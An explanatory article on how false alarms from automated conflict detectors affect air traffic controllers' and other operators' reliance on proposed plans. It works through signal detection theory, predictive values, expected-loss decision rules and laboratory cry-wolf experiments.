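# How False Alarms from Conflict Detectors Affect Operators' Reliance on Automated Plans

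## What decision does an operator face when an alarm questions an automated plan?

A conflict detector is an automated function that warns when it predicts that a planned movement will break a safety limit, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft. Air traffic controllers, pilots and people who supervise uncrewed vehicles use these detectors. In some of these jobs, other software proposes the movement, such as a shorter route or a detour around a storm. When the detector warns about a proposed plan, the operator must decide what to do about the plan. Many of the warnings are false alarms, meaning that the plan would have led to no conflict if carried out.

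NASA's Direct-To tool for air traffic controllers is a simple case. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2006), the software computes two trajectories for each tracked aircraft, one along the filed flight plan and one straight to a later waypoint. If the straight route saves more than a minute, a conflict probe checks it against other traffic. The software then adds the flight to the controller's list, with its potential time saving and conflict status.

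Suppose the list shows a route that would save four minutes but marks it as in conflict. The controller can dismiss the alarm and accept the route, or heed the alarm and reject or change the route. She can also cross-check the alarm against the underlying tracks, speeds and altitudes before deciding.

Controllers in the United States have a comparable tool for en route traffic, and the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* instructs them to evaluate conflict probe alerts. Evaluation can be a glance or a careful reconstruction of both flights, so controllers must still decide how much to check. The operator is not always a controller. McNally (2013) presented a NASA system, on trial at American Airlines, that proposes reroutes around bad weather. Its display shows the minutes saved, the minutes to any traffic conflict and the congestion along the new route, next to buttons for accepting,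 rejecting or cancelling.

### Two functions that can fail separately

The automation in these examples includes a planner, which looks for a route that saves time, and a detector, which estimates whether that route brings two aircraft too close together. Kuchar and Yang's *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods* similarly distinguishes detection (deciding when someone should act) from resolution (deciding what the action should be), though it adds that the two are hard to separate in practice. Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) uses a four-stage scheme in which automation gathers information, diagnoses the situation, selects an action or carries it out. A detector belongs to the diagnosis stage and a planner to the selection stage.

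A false alarm is an error of the detector, and the route it concerns may be excellent. The detector's silence is evidence only about conflicts and doesn't show that the route avoids a crowded sector or really saves four minutes. However, the planner and the detector may use the same trajectory forecast, so one bad wind estimate could make both the promised saving and the conflict prediction wrong.

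For any plan the detector produces one of four outcomes, and the cost of each depends on what the operator then does.

| Detector outcome | The operator accepts the plan | The operator rejects or changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hit: alarm, real conflict | The conflict develops, and someone has to resolve it later with less time | The operator avoids the conflict and gives up a saving that was never safely available |
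| False alarm: alarm, sound plan | The flight gets its saving; the alarm costs an interruption | The flight loses its saving for nothing, and the replacement takes work |
| Miss: silence, real conflict | The conflict develops without a warning | The operator avoids the conflict through her own judgement, or by luck |
| Correct silence: silence, sound plan | The flight gets its saving | The flight loses its saving for nothing |

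A conflict here is a loss of required spacing, not a collision. Controllers may still notice it, and if they don't, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issues an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. A miss therefore doesn't always lead to disaster, but it is still usually the worst outcome in the table.

In every row, cross-checking adds what Schuler describes as a second stage of the decision, which takes more mental effort and delays the response. If the operator has other work to do, the delay affects that work too.

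Once a controller rejects a route, nobody flies it, so nobody finds out whether the alarm was true. An operator who heeds every alarm without checking could work for years with only a vague idea of how many were false. Whether an alarm counts as false also depends on the definition of a conflict. Some detectors count a conflict wherever two aircraft *could* come too close within the margins of error of their predicted paths. An alarm can then be correct by the detector's definition but false for the operator's purposes, because the aircraft would have passed each other safely.

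### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe how a person or device picks out real events from noise. It separates a detector's sensitivity from its response criterion, or threshold. Sensitivity is how well the detector's evidence distinguishes plans with conflicts from sound plans. The threshold is how much evidence the detector requires before it sounds an alarm.

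Some detectors compute a predicted miss distance for every plan. If forecasts were perfect, all the plans with conflicts would fall below the safety limit and all the sound ones above it. With real forecasts the two groups overlap, so somebody has to choose a threshold for the alarm within the overlap. This decision is separate from the forecasting, and several of the 33 models in Kuchar and Yang's survey compute a miss distance or a probability of conflict without setting a threshold.

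The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of real conflicts that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans that set it off. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means performance no better than guessing, and Schuler considers a d′ of about 5 near-perfect discrimination.

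Changing an alert's threshold reduces either misses or false alarms and increases the other, without changing the alert's sensitivity. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe built two versions of an alert for student pilots. The first caught 36 of 46 conflicts and flagged 10 of 34 harmless encounters. The second had a lower threshold, and it caught 42 of the 46 conflicts but flagged 16 of the 34 harmless encounters. The lower threshold therefore produced six fewer misses and six more false alarms, while sensitivity (d′) was 1.33 in the first version and roughly 1.4 in the second. Wickens and Colcombe say designers usually choose the lower threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

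A designer who wants fewer errors of both kinds needs better evidence, and for plans better evidence is hard to get.

### Why looking further ahead makes it worse

A route that saves an aircraft four minutes takes much longer than that to fly, so a detector must predict positions many minutes ahead to test it. Small errors in speed, wind or heading grow over that time. Pilots and controllers may also change the flight path for reasons that no forecast includes.

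Pereboom (2019), in *A Data-Driven comparison of Trajectory Prediction methodologies using ADS-B data*, used records of real flights to measure how prediction errors grow with time. He projected each aircraft forward from its current position and speed and compared the projection with where it went. At 5 minutes and 20 seconds ahead, one projection in ten was off by more than the size of the protected zone around an aircraft, rising to three in ten at around nine minutes. Typical errors were up to three times larger below 30,000 feet than above, because controllers redirect aircraft more often at lower altitudes. Adding flight-plan data improved only predictions more than about ten minutes ahead.

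Pereboom also tried a detector that accounted for the spread of possible positions. It missed far fewer conflicts than the simple projection, but it produced more false alarms and was less accurate overall. That may well be the right tradeoff for a safety system.

Detection is especially unreliable at the edge of the prediction window. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, modelled position and velocity errors for drones and found that the chance of detecting a conflict drops below 50% when the predicted intrusion lies exactly at the look-ahead limit. But a detector repeats its calculation as the aircraft approach each other, so it can still raise an alarm later for a conflict it missed at first. Waiting is therefore a kind of cross-checking, and Wickens and Colcombe similarly note that pilots who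 respond later have better information. However, the aircraft keeps flying the longer route in the meantime, and the saving usually shrinks.

### A thousand plans

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if conflicts are rare. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 routes and 20 of them contain a conflict, a base rate of 2%. The detector flags 95% of the routes with conflicts and 10% of the sound ones. These invented figures are fairly generous because they imply a d′ of 2.93, about twice that of the alerts in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments.

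| | Conflict | Sound plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| Silence | 1 | 882 | 883 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true, here 19 of 117, or 16%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct, here 882 of 883, or 99.9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same PPV directly, with *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

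PPV = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F) = 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.098) = 0.16

Writers use "false-alarm rate" for both the share of sound plans that the detector flags, which is only 10% here, and the share of its alarms that are false, which is 84%. Operators experience the second rate. Wickens and Colcombe note that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

Such an alarm is still informative. It raises the chance that a plan contains a conflict from 2% to 16%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1%. Whether 16% is enough to justify giving up the route depends on how harmful it would be to abandon a safe route, compared with keeping one that contains a conflict.

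The PPV in this example depends largely on the base rate, which isn't a property of the detector. Schuler illustrates the same formulas with a much weaker detector, which catches 80% of signals and flags 40% of the harmless cases (a d′ of about 1.1). Its PPV is 57%, more than three times as high, because 40 of his 100 cases contain a signal. Experimenters usually raise the base rate in this way because a study with very few signals would take too long. As a result, a laboratory alarm is often far more believable than a field alarm from an equally good detector.

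Improving the planner also raises the proportion of alarms that are false. If better software halves the number of conflicts to 10 in 1,000 plans and the detector stays the same, PPV falls from 16% to about 9%, even though the operator is safer than before.

The threshold can raise PPV again, at a price in misses. The next table holds sensitivity at 2.93 and moves only the threshold.

| Conflicts caught | Sound plans flagged | False alarms per 1,000 plans | Misses per 1,000 plans | PPV |
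|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 18 | 4 | 47% |
| 95% | 10% | 98 | 1 | 16% |
| 99% | 27% | 269 | 0.2 | 7% |

Going from the first row to the second adds about 27 false alarms for each additional conflict caught, and going from the second to the third adds more than 200. These figures assume normally distributed evidence. Pereboom found that real trajectory errors have fatter tails, so the exact numbers would differ. A designer who would have to answer for a miss could still prefer the third row. That choice looks much less attractive if operators respond to 269 false alarms by paying less attention to the true ones, a possibility known as the "cry-wolf effect".

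### Compliance, reliance and reliance on the plan

An operator can respond to a detector in two ways, and false alarms need not affect both equally. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had students perform a visual detection task, modelled on the control of a production plant, with the help of a warning indicator of varying validity. He took the results to suggest that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, developed the distinction in a conceptual analysis. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to take no precaution while it is silent. His example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies by acting against the ice when the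 warning comes on, and relies by doing nothing about ice while the warning stays off.

In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on PPV and reliance on NPV. Operators should therefore doubt the detector in the 1,000-plan example a good deal when it sounds and hardly at all when it is silent. Lowering the threshold widens this difference because it makes silence more trustworthy and alarms less so. Experiments disagree on whether people actually keep the two responses separate.

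Both terms describe behaviour, not feelings. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, point out that people sometimes report high trust in an automated system and then switch to manual control, while others report low trust and keep using a poor system, particularly under heavy workload. A trust questionnaire is therefore a weak predictor of what an operator will do with a flagged route.

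"Reliance" can mean two things when an operator has both a planner and a detector. Relying on the planner means accepting its proposed plan, while relying on the detector means taking no precaution against a conflict because no alarm has sounded. A controller who accepts an unflagged route without checking it is doing both. When an alarm sounds, the controller has to choose between the two systems, because complying with the detector means rejecting the plan.

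This makes the number of accepted plans hard to interpret on its own. A controller who accepts a flagged route may distrust the detector, or she may trust the planner so much that no warning would change her mind. A controller who rejects an unflagged route may doubt that the detector catches every conflict, or may just dislike a route through a congested sector.

Suppose operators accept 70% of a set of plans when they have no detector. With a detector, they accept 40% of comparable plans that trigger an alarm and 90% of those that don't. The 70% baseline measures reliance on the plan, the 30-point drop measures compliance with alarms, and the 20-point rise measures reliance on the detector's silence. False alarms could change any of the three.

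## When is it rational to accept a plan that an alarm has flagged?

A controller who accepts 40% of flagged routes could be accepting too many or too few. One way to judge her choices is to compare the expected loss of each option, meaning the average loss if she faced the same situation many times. The rational choice is the option with the lowest expected loss.

A simple version of the comparison needs four quantities:

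- *p* is the probability that the flagged plan contains a conflict. If the operator knows only that the alarm sounded, this is the alarm's PPV.
- *L* is the loss from accepting a plan that does contain a conflict.
- *R* is the cost of rejecting a plan, including the lost saving and the work of finding a replacement.
- *k* is the cost of a cross-check, which for now always reveals the truth.

Accepting a sound plan counts as zero loss. L is the average loss over everything that might follow a conflict, from a hurried turn to, very rarely, an accident.

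### Accepting, rejecting and checking

An operator who accepts the plan loses L with probability p, so her expected loss is pL. If she rejects it, she loses R for certain. If she checks it, she loses k, plus R if the check finds a conflict, so her expected loss is k + pR.

Suppose she has no way to check. Accepting is then cheaper than rejecting when pL is less than R, or:

p < R/L

The operator should therefore dismiss the alarm only if its PPV is below the harm from rejecting the plan divided by the harm from a conflict. If a conflict is 20 times as harmful as a rejection, she should heed any alarm with a PPV above 5%, even if it is more likely to be false than true.

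The next table applies the PPV from the 1,000-plan example, 16.2%, to two sets of costs in arbitrary units.

| | L = 100, R = 5, k = 1 | L = 20, R = 5, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of accepting | 16.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected cost of rejecting | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of checking | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Best choice | Check | Accept |
| Best choice if no check exists | Reject | Accept |

With L = 100, the operator should check the plan, or reject it if she can't, even though 84% of the alarms are false. With L = 20, she should dismiss the same alarm without checking.

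The costs also determine what the detector is worth. Without a detector, p is the base rate of 2%. An operator with L = 100 would then do best to check every plan, which costs 1,100 units per 1,000 plans (1,000 checks and 20 rejections). With the detector, she can check only the 117 flagged plans. This reduces her total cost by more than two thirds, to 312 units, even though most of the alarms are false. The total consists of 117 units for the checks, 95 for rejecting the 19 plans with conflicts, and 100 for the one conflict that the detector missed.

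An operator with L = 20 does not benefit from the same detector. She should accept every plan, flagged or not, for a total loss of 400, so the alarms can only interrupt her. The detector would be useful to her at the strictest of the three thresholds compared earlier, which has a PPV of 47%. She should then heed every alarm, which would reduce her total loss to about 250.

The decision is easier when no alarm sounds, because the chance of a conflict is then about 0.1% in this example. Even with L = 100, the average loss from accepting an unflagged plan is 0.11, compared with about 1 from checking it. Checking unflagged plans would make sense only if L exceeded 888.

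### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking beats accepting when k + pR is less than pL, and it beats rejecting when k + pR is less than R. Rearranging these conditions gives the range of PPVs in which the operator should check:

k/(L − R) < p < 1 − k/R

With L = 100, R = 5 and k = 1, the operator should check the plan if the PPV is between 1% and 80%. With L = 20, R = 5 and k = 3, that range narrows to between 20% and 40%, and the detector's PPV of 16.2% is just below it. If k is greater than R(L − R)/L, the operator should never check, whatever the PPV.

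Schuler presents the same strategy and credits it to a 2024 working paper by Yang, but the formulas use the value of each correct response and the penalty for each error instead of L and R. In Schuler's example, these four amounts are equal and the penalty for checking is half as large. The operator should then ignore alarms with a PPV below 25%, heed alarms with a PPV above 75%, and cross-check in between.

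Schuler adds that between those limits the operator should comply at a rate that matches the PPV. This correctly describes the result of checking every alarm, since the operator then heeds only the true ones. But the equations don't justify heeding half of the alarms without checking them when the PPV is 50%.

Schuler applied the strategy to an experiment in which 125 students played drone operators. In each ten-second trial, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, for up to 10 points, and reported whether a threat was present, for up to 5 points. An automated aid also indicated whether there was a threat. Students could check this by switching to a set of images, but they could not see the tracking task while they looked.

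On average, students scored 3.97 fewer tracking points in trials with a cross-check than in trials without one. A correct answer about the threat earned at most 5 points and a wrong answer lost none, so a check that lowered the tracking score by 2.5 points or more could not be worthwhile at any PPV. Schuler therefore concluded that the best strategy was never to check. Students should have heeded every alarm if the PPV was above 50% and dismissed every alarm if it was below.

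This conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of k. Students chose when to check, so those who checked often may have been worse at tracking anyway. Still, the true value of k would have to be more than a third below Schuler's estimate for checking to be worthwhile.

### Adding the operator's own evidence

Operators usually have evidence besides the alarm. A controller may see that two aircraft are converging, or remember that one of the pilots is about to slow down. Signal detection theory expresses the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among plans with conflicts than among sound plans.

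The operator should reject a plan when her updated probability of a conflict exceeds R/L. By Bayes' theorem, this happens when the likelihood ratio of her own evidence exceeds:

β = (1 − p)/p × R/(L − R)

This β is her response criterion. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the general form of the formula. The operator needs two criteria because p has one value after an alarm and another after silence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) derives both by replacing the base rate in the ordinary formula with each value of p, and credits the idea to a 1985 paper by Robinson and Sorkin.

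The two criteria can be very far apart. With L = 20 and R = 5, as before, an operator without a detector should reject a plan only if her evidence is at least 16 times as common among plans with conflicts as among plans without them. The required ratio falls to 1.7 after an alarm and rises to 294 when there is no alarm.

Suppose an operator notices a crossing pattern that is three times as common among plans with conflicts as among plans without them. If the alarm has sounded, the pattern raises the chance of a conflict from 16% to 37%, and she should reject the plan. If the alarm has not sounded, she should accept the plan despite the pattern. An observer who didn't know about the alarm might think she was inconsistent.

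Changing the costs shifts both criteria by the same factor. With L = 100 and no time for a full check, the operator should reject a flagged plan unless her own evidence favours the plan being sound by almost four to one. The ratio between the criteria stays at 171 because, as Meyer and Kuchar point out, it depends only on how well the detector discriminates and where its threshold lies.

Meyer and Kuchar's example has a much weaker detector. The operator and the alert each have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The operator's evidence is measured on a scale where zero is midway between the average harmless case and the average real one. Her best cutoff is −0.693 without an alert system, about −1.321 after an alert and 0.313 after silence. Even with this detector, her cutoff should therefore differ by more than one and a half standard deviations between silence and an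 alert.

However, combining the two sources often improves sensitivity only slightly. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest sensitivity that a person and a binary alert can reach together. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. A person with a d′ of 1 gains little from an alert with a d′ of 0.5 (1.08 together) and adds little to an alert with a d′ of 2 (2.06 together). By their approximate formula, adding this person to the detector in the 1,000-plan example would raise d′ only from 2.93 to 2.95.

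In Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, an operator who gives a poor alert too much weight can do worse than she would have done alone, and one who gives an excellent alert too little weight does worse than the alert would have done without her. This risk is smallest when the operator and the alert have similar sensitivity, which is also when combining them helps most.

### The ResQu model and the milk containers

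An operator who adds little information has only a small influence on the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that influence. For a simple alert, their formula is:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action, Y is the alert's output, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains for someone who knows the alert's output. The score is 0 if the output fully determines her action and 1 if her actions have no relation to the output.

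In the 1,000-plan example, an operator who rejects every flagged plan and accepts every other plan scores 0. If she checks each alarm and rejects only the 19 plans with real conflicts, she scores about 0.55. The score measures the alarm's influence on her decisions, not their quality, since an operator who tossed a coin for each plan would score 1.

The ResQu model assumes a rational operator with the two criteria described above. If an alarm is trustworthy enough, her criterion after an alarm becomes so lenient that she is unlikely to have evidence that could justify dismissing it. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) reports such a case in an Israeli dairy.

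The dairy stores milk in 30 containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, an operator in the control room presses a button to flush it with detergent. A faulty sensor sometimes indicates that a full container is empty, and an operator who acts on this false alert ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. To check a container, the operator has to walk to it, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes about 15 minutes. If the container is empty, the delay costs the dairy 750 shekels.

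Each container produces 4.8 true alerts a day, and all 30 together produce about one false alert a month, so the PPV is 99.975%. Operators also remember when they last filled a container, and they estimated that this lets them judge its state correctly 90% of the time.

Suppose an operator remembers filling the container recently and believes the alert is false. The chance that the container is empty is still 99.8%. The expected cost of flushing it is about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for going to look. Douer and colleagues conclude that the operator should always comply, even when he suspects a false alert, and that his responsibility score is therefore zero.

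The figures leave out costs that are harder to measure, such as damage to the operator's reputation. Including them is unlikely to change the result, because a suspicious operator should go and look only if ruining a container would cost at least around 330,000 shekels.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

These calculations assume that the operator knows the PPV, which is doubtful if she rejects most flagged plans without checking them. With L = 100 and k = 1, a wrong estimate hardly matters, because checking is the best choice whether the PPV is 5% or 75%. A wrong estimate matters more with L = 20 and k = 3, because an operator who thinks the PPV is 50% would reject the plan and take a loss of 5, when accepting it would lead to an average loss of only 3.2.

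People may also get their beliefs about reliability from sources other than experience. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when the user of an AI agent should stop to confirm its work. It warns that optimistic claims based on benchmark scores can lead users to verify less or not at all. The true PPV can also change. ResQu assumes constant probabilities, but if conflicts become more common in heavy traffic, the same alarm is more credible there than on a quiet night.

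Another assumption is that errors in the operator's evidence are unrelated to errors in the detector's. This is doubtful if the controller's display uses the detector's own trajectory forecast. For example, if the detector has already used the crossing pattern that is three times more common among conflicts to raise the alarm, the controller learns nothing new by seeing it. The chance of a conflict remains 16%, and with L = 20 she should accept the plan, but if she counts the pattern twice, she will reject it. A pilot's report of an intended speed change would be better evidence, assuming the detector didn't have it.

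Checks can also be wrong. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) contains a proof about an AI agent that can act, abstain or consult an imperfect verifier, and the same mathematics applies to an operator. A check is useful only if its result could change her decision, so she shouldn't run it if she would accept the plan even after a bad result or reject it even after a good one.

Suppose a check is right 90% of the time. Of the 117 flagged plans, it clears on average 88.2 sound plans and 1.9 plans with conflicts, so a plan that passes still has a 2.1% chance of a conflict. With L = 100, R = 5 and k = 1, the expected loss from checking rises from 1.8 to 3.8, but checking is still better than rejecting. If L is above about 237, even a 2.1% chance is too high, and the operator should reject every flagged plan without checking. She should also skip the check if L is below about 8, because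 she would accept the plan even if the check found a conflict.

An imperfect check can be worth making at moderate stakes but useless at very high ones, which contradicts some of the intuition from the simple rule. When the check is perfect, raising the stakes strengthens the case for checking the plan rather than accepting it, and never weakens the case for checking rather than rejecting it.

The assumption that L, R and k can be measured on one scale may be the hardest to defend, because L is mostly about safety, R about minutes and fuel, and k about attention. *When Should Users Check?* avoids the problem by counting only time, but its discussion says that a fuller model should include money, emotional costs and risk. It also suggests mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy.

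To choose between accepting and rejecting, though, the operator needs only the ratio of L to R, not their exact values. At a PPV of 16.2%, accepting is right if a conflict is less than about 6.2 times as bad as a needless rejection. That is still difficult to judge, but she does so implicitly whenever she accepts or rejects a flagged plan.

Whether accepting the plan is rational also depends on whose costs count. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the operator and the whole system have the same payoffs. At the dairy, Douer and colleagues asked five employees about an operator who had heeded a false alert and ruined a container of milk. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him fully responsible, although his responsibility under the model was zero. An operator who expects that reaction has a personal reason to check more often than the dairy's finances would justify.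 Payments or penalties could raise or lower his private costs.

### Why leaving an aid unused can be rational

A designer may overlook some of the costs of using an aid, particularly the time it takes. Kirlik made this argument about an autopilot in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991) and published a journal version in 1993.

In Kirlik's experiment, crews flew a simulated scout helicopter while typing commands to four other helicopters. They could fly the scout by hand or use an autopilot, which was slower and burned more fuel. The designers expected one-person crews to switch on the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards. None of the five one-person crews did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two switched between modes, but they were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than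 at other times.

Switching on the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the commands were urgent, so the crew could lose one of its other helicopters if it delayed. Kirlik built a Markov decision model, which calculates the best action in each situation when actions affect what happens next. The model had four situations, depending on whether the autopilot was on and whether a message needed typing. In each, the crew could choose manual or automatic control.

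Kirlik then varied the set-up time, the pilot's skill and the penalty for delaying a message. When there was no penalty and the pilot flew 40% better than the autopilot, a set-up time of one second made it best to switch to the autopilot whenever the crew had to type, as the designers had intended. If set-up took more than seven seconds, it was best to fly by hand throughout. At the highest penalty he tested, switching back and forth was best only if set-up took a second or less. Otherwise, it was best to stay in one mode.

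Kirlik concluded that many of the crews may have been acting appropriately, but he didn't show that they were. He couldn't measure the penalty for delay precisely, and with only five crews, some could have settled on a sensible strategy by habit or luck. He also didn't claim that his model described how people arrive at a strategy.

As with autopilots, cross-checking a flagged plan has a hidden burden, and k rises when the operator is busy. At a PPV of 16.2%, an operator with L = 100 should check flagged plans when k is below 4.2 and reject them unchecked when it is higher. An operator with L = 20 should check them when k is below 2.4 and accept them unchecked when it is higher. Heavy workload can therefore make it rational for one operator to reject every flagged plan and for another to accept every one. Real operators may not adjust this way, but a supervisor who sees an operator stop checking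 during a busy hour can't conclude from that alone that the operator has become careless.

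## Do false alarms make operators ignore alarms in the laboratory?

Researchers usually cite Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* for the idea that repeated false alarms weaken the response to true ones. Laboratory studies of this cry-wolf effect typically give people two tasks at once, one with an imperfect alarm. The experiments have found that people who distrust the alarm may ignore it, respond late or look at the underlying data first, depending heavily on whether they can check the alarm and how busy they are. For a controller, ignoring a true alarm could mean accepting a route with a conflict, while a short delay may do no harm if the conflict is still ten minutes away.

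### Responding as often as the alarms are true

*Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested alarms with PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75%. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports that most of that study's participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. Only about 10% of participants responded to every alarm when the PPV was 75% or to none when it was 25%.

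Probability matching sounds sensible, but it wastes information. Suppose a share *p* of the alarms is true, and the operator can't tell which. If she heeds a random share *p* of them, the proportion of correct decisions is:

p² + (1 − p)²

At a PPV of 75%, matching gives 62.5% correct responses, while heeding every alarm would give 75%. At a PPV of 25%, matching also gives 62.5%, while dismissing every alarm would give 75%. Matching does as well as the better of the other two strategies only when the PPV is 50%, or when it is 0% or 100% and there is nothing to guess.

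Matching can be much more harmful if a missed conflict is worse than a needless rejection. If the operator from the earlier example, with L = 100 and R = 5, has an alarm with a PPV of 25% that she can't check, her expected loss per alarm is 5 if she heeds every alarm and 25 if she dismisses every alarm. Matching gives an expected loss of 20, which is nearly as bad as having no alarm.

Response times suggest that people slow down at a threshold more than gradually as the PPV falls. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, people mostly responded quickly when the PPV was 39% or higher and mostly slowly when it was 25%, the lowest value tested.

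### What the averages hide

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments of their own, with 256 students in total. Each student worked in the simulated control room of a chemical plant, where about six containers a minute went through a quality check. An automatic monitor showed a green light to signal a good container and a red light, the alarm, to signal a bad one. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. Each correct container decision earned two points, each wrong one lost two, and each correct order earned 1.5. Part of the students' pay depended on their points.

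The monitor caught 80% of the bad containers and flagged 40% of the good ones, giving a d′ of 1.09. The researchers kept these rates fixed and varied the share of bad containers from 5% to 81%, which produced five groups with PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Students practised with feedback and then saw a table of the monitor's actual hits and errors, so they had little reason to misjudge the PPV.

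In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second block of trials, they responded to about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 10% and to almost all of them at 70% and 90%. The effect was large, with a partial η² of 0.54. (Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside.)

Few of the students in the groups with PPVs of up to 50% were probability matching, although the average response rates looked like almost perfect matching. Of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, and three responded to practically every alarm. The other 16 responded to only some alarms, but to more than matching would require. They responded to 20% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, 47% at 30% and 66% at 50%, although the difference from matching wasn't statistically significant in the 30% group.

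The students who ignored nearly every alarm at a PPV of 10% or 30% chose the option that earned the most points. At a PPV of 30%, responding to a random 47% of alarms is right 51% of the time, while ignoring them all is right 70% of the time. Ignoring alarms also left more time for arithmetic, and the groups with PPVs of up to 50% completed more orders than the others.

So the cry-wolf effect in this experiment was mostly a reasonable response to the payoffs. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm, instead of leaving the decision to the operator, when nobody can check the alarm and misses do far more harm than false alarms, as in power plants and aircraft.

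### Students who can check rarely ignore

A controller can usually check an alarm by looking at the tracks behind it. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2003 review in which Bliss compared his own experiments on alarms with PPVs of 50% to 75%. At most 12% of participants settled on responding to nearly all or nearly none of the alarms when they could check them, compared with up to 52% when they couldn't.

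In the second of the four control-room experiments, the 80 students could also check the container by opening an image that always showed its true state. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do any arithmetic.

Students almost stopped ignoring alarms. In the groups with PPVs of 10% and 30%, only two students ignored more than half of the alarms, and none ignored more than 90%. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 70%. At 90%, students heeded most alarms without checking. As a result, students made the best decisions when alarms were least believable. They made the right choice for 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, but for only 82% at a PPV of 70%, where they more often trusted the alarm.

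The other two experiments made checking harder. In one, students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which lengthened a check to about 14 seconds. In the other, the check was unchanged, but students had a third task, exchanging the coolant in a series of tanks.

| Experiment | Students | Length of a check | Other tasks | Usual response at PPV 10% | At PPV 30% | At PPV 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
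| 1 | 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignore | Ignore | Heed |
| 2 | 80 | 8 seconds | 1 | Check | Check | Check |
| 3 | 60 | 14 seconds | 1 | Check | Check | Check |
| 4 | 60 | 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore | Check | Heed |

Participants checked alarms only slightly less when each check took longer (partial η² of 0.03). Adding a third task reduced checking considerably more (0.13) and brought back the cry-wolf effect at a PPV of 10%, where three of the 12 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

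By a rough estimate from the payoffs, checking alarms was worthwhile for the students only at PPVs between about 29% and 71%. In the first experiment, students with PPVs of up to 50% completed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, or about one every ten seconds, so they lost a little over one point by spending eight seconds on a check. A wrong decision about an alarm left them four points worse off, because they lost two points instead of gaining two. At a PPV of 10%, a student who ignored every alarm would be wrong one time in ten, so a check would save only 0.4 points on average.

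The 14-second check lost students about two points, which was the most it could gain them, even at a PPV of 50%. Students with this check still checked most alarms, although they were in much the same position as those in Schuler's drone experiment, where checking lost more tracking points than it could earn.

They also treated the two kinds of mistake differently, although both lost two points. At a PPV of 90%, many students accepted a 10% chance of sending a good container for rework, but at a PPV of 10%, they wouldn't accept the same chance of letting a bad one pass. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses feel worse than the points implied. They also suggest that people may find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following an aid than one made by ignoring it.

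The students were probably more willing to heed alarms than operators would be, because their check was never wrong and heeding an alarm took only a couple of clicks, far less work than replacing a rejected route.

### Late responses to true alarms

False alarms can also slow people down. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had participants fly a simulated uncrewed aircraft while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems for failures. The two experiments had 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. Participants handled system failures worse when the failure alert gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that false alarms affect compliance, misses affect reliance, and the two responses are relatively independent.

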